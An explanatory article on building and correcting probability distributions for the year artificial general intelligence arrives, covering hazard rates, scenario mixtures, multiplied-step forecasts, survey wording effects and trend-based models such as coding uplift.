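# Probability distributions for the year AGI arrives, and how to correct them for bias

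## What a probability distribution over the year of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Computer scientists have worked towards it since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, usually taken as the start of the field, and nobody knows when they will succeed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published forecasts. Language models did most of the drafting, which the researchers directed and checked. Prediction markets and models built on computing trends gave central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047.

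A probability distribution gives a fuller forecast of AGI's arrival than a single year does, because it assigns a probability to every year and to the possibility that AGI never comes. The distribution can be too early or too late, and also too narrow or too wide. People are tempted to shift it towards later years because seventy years of research have not produced AGI, at least on the stricter definitions, and because large projects usually finish later than their planners expect. How far either fact should shift the distribution depends on what its probabilities mean.

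### Four ways to write down one forecast

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can count how often it arrives per year, as an actuary counts deaths. The probabilities in these forecasts are subjective, meaning that each one measures how strongly a person believes something. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, describes his figures as reasonable degrees of belief and not as objective chances. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 30% should value a prize for "AGI by 2030" exactly as much as the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Under the rules of probability, the probabilities for all the years, plus "never", must sum to 100%, and arrival by 2031 can't be less probable than arrival by 2030.

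Here is an invented forecast, made on 1 January 2027.

| Year | Probability for the year | Cumulative probability | Survival probability | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% | 60% | 17% |
| 2030 | 12% | 52% | 48% | 20% |
| 2031 | 12% | 64% | 36% | 25% |
| Later or never | 36% | – | – | – |

The cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of a given year. The survival probability, a term from the statistics of lifetimes, is one minus that, the chance that AGI has not arrived. The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The hazard rate h(t) equals the year's probability p(t) divided by the survival probability at the end of the year before, S(t−1), so h(t) = p(t) / S(t−1). For 2029 that is 12% divided by 72%, or about 17%.

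The four columns hold the same information, so any one of them is enough to calculate the other three. For example, subtracting each hazard rate from 1 and multiplying the results gives the survival probability: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.833 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.36.

From 2029 to 2031, the yearly probability column stays at 12% while the hazard rate column rises from 17% to 25%, because the same 12 points are a larger share of the probability that remains each year. The flat yearly probability can therefore suggest, wrongly, that the forecaster expects little to change. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, their yearly probabilities should fall over time.

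The last row may mislead because it groups someone who expects AGI in 2032 with someone who thinks AGI is impossible, and those two would plan very differently.

### Mode, median and interval

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his distributions in full. His early 2026 distribution was for the year AI matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Its mode, the most probable year, was 2028, and its median, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, was 2030. Its 80% interval, from where the cumulative probability passes 10% to where it passes 90%, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

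The mode is the easiest of these figures to misread. Kokotajlo's curve peaked in 2028, but he put only 27% on the milestone coming by the end of that year, so he thought it almost three times as likely to come later. The distribution is heavily skewed because it can't begin before the present and its tail runs on for decades. Forecasters seldom quote an average year for the same reason. The tail would make the average much later, and any probability on "never" would leave it without a finite value.

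The median is safer, but it also misleads when reported alone. A listener who hears "four years" will probably picture a range of roughly three to five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of about one year or less and a 10% chance of more than about 25 years.

The same distribution is easier to understand when grouped by US presidential term. About 28% of the probability fell before January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Dividing each term's share by the probability remaining at its start gives hazard rates of 28%, 49% and 35%, though the first covers only the three years or so left in the current term. So by Kokotajlo's figures, if the milestone has not arrived by January 2033, its chance of arriving in the following four years is 35%, compared with 49% for the previous four, a drop that a single forecast year could not show.

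Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although its authors meant it to illustrate one plausible early course. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began. By publication it had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Some readers will presumably mark the scenario wrong on 1 January 2028, even though the forecasts behind it gave considerable probability to later dates.

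### Which event?

A probability of AGI by 2030 means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. Under Davidson's definition, AGI is a computer program, or a set of programs, that matches any human at practically every cognitive task and costs no more than the human would. A machine that matched every expert at a thousand times the salary would therefore not qualify. Several narrow programs would qualify if together they covered the tasks at that cost. Sarma and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring only "most economically valuable work" rather than virtually every task.

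The survey behind the 2047 figure, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labor, also requires economic deployment, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, 69 years apart. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

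Machines can't take over all work before they are able to do it, so in any coherent set of beliefs the cumulative probability of full automation never exceeds that of high-level machine intelligence. This explains the direction of the gap but not its size, and 69 years is a long time for employers to ignore machines that are better and cheaper. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the survey questions.

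Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, replaces general definitions with lists of tests. Its easier question once had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To count, a single unified system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
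- score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could easily do each of these, according to the question's text. Davidson's collection of narrow programs would not qualify, because the system has to be unified. The arrival date is when the system is first publicly described. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

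The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its first criterion, according to a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio. The human standard also changes, from what a typical graduate finds easy to what at least some humans can do.

In August 2025 the median for the easier question, by then renamed *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2027, with half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. The median for the harder question, also on Metaculus, was July 2032, with the middle half between November 2027 and December 2041. The medians were about five years apart because the questions used different tests. On Metaculus's list of questions of 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028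 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The easier milestone had moved back sixteen months in under a year, even though AI was progressing fast. One possible reason is that the question requires a demonstration. A system may outperform professional mathematicians and still leave the question open if nobody has tried to show it learning an old Atari game.

Two people who name 2028 and 2047 may therefore expect the same progress in AI but define AGI differently. They may also disagree about the progress itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

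### Is it already here?

Some people would put the whole distribution in the past. In February 2026 four academics, with the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen as lead author, argued in *Nature* that current large language models already are AGI. As Erika Johnson summarises their case for the University of California, no individual human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. They look instead for breadth across domains and real competence within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers and hold that the best models have passed the first (adequate conversation) and the second (olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields). The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve either.

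Philosophers objected to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in the comments on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin used an old counterexample to argue that good output can't be the criterion for intelligence: a gigantic look-up table could in principle produce all the right answers, and no one would call it intelligent. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. The article replies that an oracle that only answers when asked would still be intelligent, which Conner found far too quick. Daniel Story noticed that the article's definition shifts. It begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans.

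Maudlin's objection matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because Davidson's definition concerns what programs can do and at what price. Even a look-up table would count if it met the definition. The difference between "as competent as an individual human" and "as good as any human at virtually any task" matters much more. Chen and his co-authors can be right that AI already meets the first standard while AGI in Davidson's sense is still years off.

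The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people would look back on this as roughly the time when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test.

The most striking evidence for them came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system has to explore without instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter and 62.7% in the neutral setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the open-ended world.

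George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes generality from level of ability, which people on both sides tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by generality and concludes that the language models of several years ago were already AGI. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, won't call a system AGI until it reasons better than a human after reading far less.

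By November 2026 the argument had moved on to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence was here, but he named no model and gave no specific evidence (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

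Press reports differed on whether the proof had been checked. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked it, and four days later VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called it machine-verified. Even a correct proof would cover only one kind of task. According to VentureBeat, humans still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. While people have to do that cognitive work, it is defensible to say that AGI has not arrived under definitions as strict as Davidson's or Kokotajlo's, but much harder to defend that claim under the definition in *Nature*. Anyone who treats the absence of AGI as evidence therefore needs to specify which definition they are using.

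### Beliefs before and after evidence

A prior is a person's belief before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the belief after updating on that evidence with Bayes' rule. In the invented forecast, the prior for arrival in 2028 is 18%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the posterior is 18% divided by 90%, or 20%, which is the hazard rate for 2028. The same belief can be a prior relative to one piece of evidence and a posterior relative to another. Davidson calls his result a prior because it leaves out most of what people know about AI, but he notes that it is strictly a posterior too, since it already reflects the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

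An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case, such as which abilities models still lack and how fast they are acquiring them. An outside view starts instead from how similar past cases turned out. Those cases are called the reference class, and choosing them takes judgement. Davidson's reference classes include ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. AGI would belong to both classes, which may give different probabilities.

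## Building a distribution from judgements about scenarios and years

Few people can say directly how likely AGI is to arrive in 2034. Most find it easier to list the ways AGI could come about, judge how probable each one is, and say when AGI would arrive if that one turned out to be right. A weighted average of the resulting distributions, which statisticians call a mixture, then gives a probability for every year. The procedure is as follows:

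1. Fix the event, with a definition of AGI and a rule for dating its arrival.
2. Split the future into scenarios, so that exactly one of them will turn out to be true.
3. Give each scenario a weight. The weights must add up to 100%.
4. Suppose that a scenario is true and spread its probability over the years. The forecaster can use bins (a probability for each year or group of years) or quantiles (the years by which the cumulative probability reaches, for example, 25%, 50% and 75%).
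5. Keep back some probability for "after 2100 or never".
6. For each year, multiply each scenario's probability by the scenario's weight and add up the results. In symbols, p(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + …
7. Work out the hazard rates and bets that follow from the total, and revise the inputs if they look wrong.

Scott Alexander's 2026 forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The early dates allow for AI speeding up AI research, and the later ones for progress stalling or computing power running short. Most of the probability after 2045 covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". His AGI dates refer only to what AI is able to do, because he forecasts separately how long it will then take for AI to do half of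 those jobs. He gives a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years.

Three quantiles are enough for a rough check of the hazard rates. If "by" means by the end of the year, Alexander's forecast, made during 2026, needs a hazard rate of at least 13% a year to reach 25% by the end of 2027. The rate then drops by more than half, to 5.6% a year from 2028 to 2034, as the probability rises from 25% to 50%. From 2035 to 2045 it is 6.1%. Alexander expects computing power to run short at about the time of the drop, which may explain it, but the quantiles alone don't show that the drop needs explaining.

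Scenarios are hard to judge when they overlap or when their descriptions combine too many developments. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, shrinks years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. An expert who expects the advances in research and software but not the novels has to guess which scenario fits best. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that wording and framing matter even more when the institute presents such answers as probabilities.

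### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster sits down on 31 December 2026 to forecast AGI as Davidson defines it, at no more than human cost. AGI arrives in the year programs that meet the definition first exist, whether or not anyone has released them. The forecaster uses three scenarios:

- **Current methods suffice (40%).** More computing power and steady refinement of today's techniques lead to AGI. The forecaster's quantiles are 25% by the end of 2028, a median in 2030 and 75% by the end of 2032.
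- **AGI needs new ideas (50%).** Nobody knows when these will come. The forecaster gives 32% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 85% by 2100.
- **Never (10%).** Machines can't do it at human cost, or humanity permanently loses the means or the will to build them.

The weights matter most, and there is little to base them on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, 26% thought they might be, and 4% thought AGI impossible. Splitting the "might" group evenly gives current methods about a third. These figures are shares of a small sample, not probabilities, and the answers don't quite fit together, since 22% said AGI already exists but only 19% said current methods are enough. The poll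 also used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than Davidson's, so the forecaster's 40% is, if anything, too high.

| Year | If current methods suffice | If AGI needs new ideas | Mixture | Cumulative | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 15% | 1% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 2029 | 16% | 1% | 6.9% | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| 2030 | 14% | 2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
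| 2031 | 11% | 2% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 7.1% |
| 2032 | 9% | 2% | 4.6% | 34.0% | 6.5% |
| 2033 | 7% | 3% | 4.3% | 38.3% | 6.5% |
| 2034 | 5% | 3% | 3.5% | 41.8% | 5.7% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 5.3% |
| 2036 | 3% | 3% | 2.7% | 47.6% | 4.9% |
| 2037 | 2% | 3% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 4.4% |
| 2038 | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 51.8% | 3.8% |
| 2039 | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 53.7% | 3.9% |
| 2040 | 1% | 3% | 1.9% | 55.6% | 4.1% |
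| 2041–2100 | 1% | 53% | 26.9% | 82.5% | – |
| After 2100 or never | 0% | 15% | 17.5% | – | – |

For 2030, the mixture is 0.4 × 14% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.1 × 0% = 6.6%. The last row adds the 10% for "never" to half of the 15% the forecaster gave to new ideas arriving after 2100.

The most probable single year is 2029, but the median falls at the start of 2038. That is far from the median of either scenario because it averages one in which AGI arrives around 2030 with one in which it arrives around 2050. The overall median is therefore sensitive to the weights. Moving ten percentage points from "new ideas" to "current methods" brings it forward to 2035, and moving ten the other way pushes it back to the early 2040s.

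The hazard rate for the mixture peaks at 8% in 2030 and has halved by 2038, a pattern the forecaster did not put in on purpose. Within the "current methods" scenario, the rate climbs from 10% in 2027 to 33% in 2036, and under "new ideas" it climbs to about 4%. The mixture's rate falls because every year without AGI makes the slower scenarios more probable. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, "current methods" would hold only 2.4 of the remaining 52.4 points, or less than 5%. If the forecaster thinks they would still give current methods more weight than that, the scenario needs a longer tail.

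Bets are another way to test the numbers. A forecaster who believes the table should be willing to pay up to $24 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. They should also pay up to $27.50 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives from 2031 to 2035, with a refund if it arrives sooner, because 20.9 of the 76 percentage points remaining at the start of 2031 fall in those five years. A forecaster who would pay $40 for the second ticket puts that chance at 40% or more, so the table doesn't match their beliefs.

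Real bets on AGI are more awkward. In 2020, on the web forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo put the probability of AGI before 2030 at 39% and another user put it at 5%. A third user proposed that they bet at 22%, halfway between, so Kokotajlo would receive $78 if AGI came before 2030 and pay $22 if it didn't. Each side would expect to gain $17 by its own probability. Kokotajlo objected that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money. In an earlier bet, a sponsor had solved this problem by paying him his possible winnings up front as a loan.

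### The LessWrong thread of August 2020

The bet came up in a thread where users posted whole distributions for human-level AGI. They entered bins into an online tool that covered 2021 to 2100 and counted "never" as part of "after 2100".

The AI researcher Ethan Perez posted a distribution that mixes two scenarios. He gave 25% to AGI from scaling up and combining existing techniques. This is the product of his probabilities for three stages: a language model with human-level ability (3/4), then vision (2/3), then the ability to act in the world (1/2). His median estimates for how long the stages would take were 2.5, 4 and 2 years, or 8.5 years in total, giving 2029. His shortest times for all three stages give 2024, and his longest give 2037.

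Perez assigned the other 75% to AGI that needs several fundamental breakthroughs. He considered these too hard to predict, so he spread the probability evenly over the century, except for 15 points that he placed after 2100. He had initially placed 5 points there but raised the figure after feedback. The 15 points covered missing insights, insufficient computing power, and a remainder for delays and unknowns.

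Spreading probability evenly over the years makes the hazard rate rise for purely arithmetical reasons. Perez's breakthrough scenario had 60 of its 75 points spread over about 80 years, or 0.75 points a year. The hazard rate is 1% in 2021, when all 75 points are still to come, and nearly 5% in the last year before 2100, when fewer than 16 are left. Commenters suggested a probability that decays over time, since researchers tend to find the easiest insights first, though a growing research community would have the opposite effect.

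Another user found the sharp peak around 2029 suspicious. Perez replied that it came from believing that existing techniques had a fairly high chance of leading to AGI and that, if they did, AGI would arrive within about 13 years, before scaling reached its limits. A broader objection in the thread was that a single model of AI progress can give a sharp date and still be wrong. Averaging several models would give a lower and wider peak. The same objection applies to the worked example, where the "current methods" scenario puts half of its probability in the four years from 2029 to 2032.

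A distribution that leaves out "never" can imply the opposite of what the forecaster believes. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, argued that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He thought it had a chance only if quantum computers became powerful enough, around 2035 to 2037, and otherwise expected that it would never come. His first graph showed no probability after the peak in those years, so taken literally it made AGI nearly certain by 2037. A friend then advised him to put the remaining probability after 2100.

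The thread's organisers averaged the most popular distributions, weighting each by its votes, and got a median of June 2047. The combined distribution had roughly 30% of its probability by 2036 and a fifth after 2100. Votes measure how much readers liked a distribution, which may have little to do with its accuracy. The participants were also forecasting different events. One forecast "transformative" AI because he didn't know what the others meant by AGI, another forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and a third would not have counted a collection of separate AI services that together did most useful work as AGI.

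### Multiplying many steps

Perez multiplied the probabilities of three stages, which is a small example of a common method. The forecaster lists everything that has to happen, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplies the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a stricter event than Davidson's because theirs includes physical work. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale.

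| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and scale them up | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
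| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and the 16% for running costs lowers it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and guess that there is an 80% chance AGI will need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that in either direction. They estimate that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times worse than the brain in cost and energy efficiency, and expect that gap to shrink by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years. Most of the 16% therefore depends on AGI needing far less computation than a brain.

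The strict definition accounts for only part of the low result. Davidson's definition doesn't require robots or mass production, and without those steps, the probabilities of the remaining eight multiply to about 1.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". The factors would need to average 79% (geometric mean) for their product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. A forecaster who considers 80% a confident answer and gives it for every factor will therefore end up at about 10%, whatever the topic.

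Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid when each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but people find such probabilities hard to estimate when the steps share a cause. If five steps each have a 60% chance, multiplying gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. But the 60% might be an average over two equally likely kinds of world, easy ones where every step has a 90% chance and hard ones where every step has a 30% chance. The probability that all five succeed is then ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵, or 30%. The correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, rising because each success makes it more likely that the world is an easy one.

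Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided this mistake. For a world on track to AGI, they raised their estimates of chip and power production and of the risks of war and regulation. But the later steps also depend on when the algorithms arrive. If researchers find them in 2030, there are 13 years left to build the robots and factories, but if they find them in 2041, there are only two. Worlds in which AGI already learns fast and runs cheaply are mostly worlds where the algorithms came early. In those worlds, 60% for robots and 46% for production look too low, particularly if AI can do much of the engineering. How much too low depends on how much AI would speed up that engineering, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a smaller speed-up than their critics do.

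A chain of steps also leaves out routes where success at one step makes up for failure at another. Very efficient algorithms would make a huge expansion of chip factories unnecessary, and a clever enough AI could get useful work out of clumsy robots. Similarly, a student's chance of a better-than-average total over five exams is about one half, rather than the one in 32 you get by multiplying the chances of beating the average in each exam, because a good mark can offset a bad one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allow for this in their last five steps. For example, they give a 95% chance that a depression won't delay AGI past 2043, based on a 10% chance of a severe depression in 20 years and a 50% chance that it would cause such a delay. They are less flexible about technology, where they treat every requirement as necessary for AGI.

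The true probability is very likely higher than 0.4%, even for their strict definition. The list of requirements is still useful for building a mixture. A forecaster can turn shared causes, such as "the algorithms come early", into scenarios and then multiply a few steps within each one, where the steps are closer to independent.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

All these methods assume that people have stable probabilities to report. The best evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The researchers randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The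 other received fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence) and gave a probability for each.

Answers to both kinds of question are points on the same cumulative curve, so a coherent person would give the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers asked to name years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. Those asked to name probabilities gave median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, and 50% within 40 years. The first group thus put the chance within 20 years at 50%, and the second put it at 30%.

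After curve fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away for the group that named years and 34 years away for the group that named probabilities. This 17-year difference is somewhat larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give as typical for such effects. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts researchers had already reported such an effect in all the forecasting questions of the 2016 survey. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally.

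The effect doesn't always make forecasts later. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both wordings to ask when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. In the curves fitted to AI researchers' answers, the median probability for 2030 was 22% with fixed dates and 8% with fixed probabilities. The two wordings agreed at about 50% for 2050, but for 2060 fixed dates gave the lower figure, 53% compared with 65%. In both surveys, fixed dates led to a flatter curve. The wording can therefore change the width of a distribution as well as its median.

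Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" made a much larger difference. The 69 years between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor can't come from the time companies need to adopt AI, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, at least if respondents followed the instructions. Both questions told them to think of feasibility and not adoption. Grace and colleagues consider several other explanations:

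- The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines could take over. Thinking through hard examples may have pushed people towards later dates.
- Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought of adoption despite the instructions.

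The gap remained in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart.

### From three answers to one curve

The researchers need a full curve for every respondent so that they can combine groups that answered different questions. They fit a gamma distribution, a family of waiting-time curves with one parameter for the shape and another for the scale. A program searches for the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. The median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years fit well, since a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 years and 90% after 53 years.

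Individual answers often fit worse, because two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which overstated the odds by a factor of 777. He attributes this to the use of squared differences, which treat an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Moving from 50% to 55% barely changes the odds, but moving from 94% to 99% changes them from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1. He recommends the log loss instead, −Σ[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. Neither this change nor using flexible curves that pass through all three points made much difference to the survey's overall result, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

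The gamma curve is a poor choice for a forecaster with distinct scenarios in mind. Its hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant, but it can't rise and then fall, so no gamma curve would reproduce the hump in the worked example. The curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't include a chance that AGI never arrives. When respondents wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years and found that the exact number didn't matter. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the curves. Of the 164 people who completed their survey of attendees at AI conferences in 2018, 15 gave such an answer for AI that can do 99% of human tasks. Leaving out the most sceptical 9% makes the combined forecast for that milestone too early.

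The last step is to average the respondents' curves. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for each year, which produces a mixture in which each respondent is a scenario with equal weight. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few enormous answers distort the mean. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the mean raw answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year, which gives a more concentrated curve than the mean. The median is lower than the mean for early years, because a minority of confident respondents pulls the mean up, and higher for late years. He also considers the geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive to extreme answers. For two forecasters at 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls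 only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. He couldn't use this method for the survey, because for almost any year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

Adamczewski also pools the questions about tasks and occupations because they ask for nearly the same thing. With pooling and medians, the survey gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. By his calculation, the original method applied to tasks alone gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The same survey can thus yield a median of 2047 or 2073, depending on the method. Pooling seems reasonable, since there is no good reason to report only the earlier of two answers to almost the same question. The case for medians is weaker, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that they are an improvement.

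A person building their own distribution can ask themselves both kinds of question, preferably on different days. The forecaster in the worked example has a 50% chance by early 2038. Suppose they then estimate the chance of AGI within 11 years, without looking back at that answer, and say 30%. That inconsistency is as large as the one in the survey. They can think further until the two answers agree or, if they still differ, average the two cumulative curves. The size of the disagreement also gives them a rough idea of how little weight to put on the exact median.

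## Building a distribution from a measured trend

In the worked example, the forecaster had to guess how soon AGI would arrive if current methods suffice. A measured trend can replace part of that guess. The forecaster picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, estimates its present value and its doubling time, and decides what value would count as the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, then

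months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone value / present value).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. For example, a quantity that doubles every six months needs three doublings, or 18 months, to grow from 5 to 40.

Nobody knows the three inputs exactly, so the forecaster gives each one a distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the date AGI arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that give a date in 2029 is the forecast's probability for that year.

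### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published its latest model in August 2026. The model forecasts the arrival of Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This milestone is a step toward AGI and could come well before it.

The quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the gain, uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

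Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x at Automated Coder | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

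The milestone value matters least, because doubling the required gain adds only one doubling time, or five months. The 32x in the last row is the median from the group's full model, in which the uplift at Automated Coder follows from the other assumptions. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the full model doesn't account for companies being able to use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

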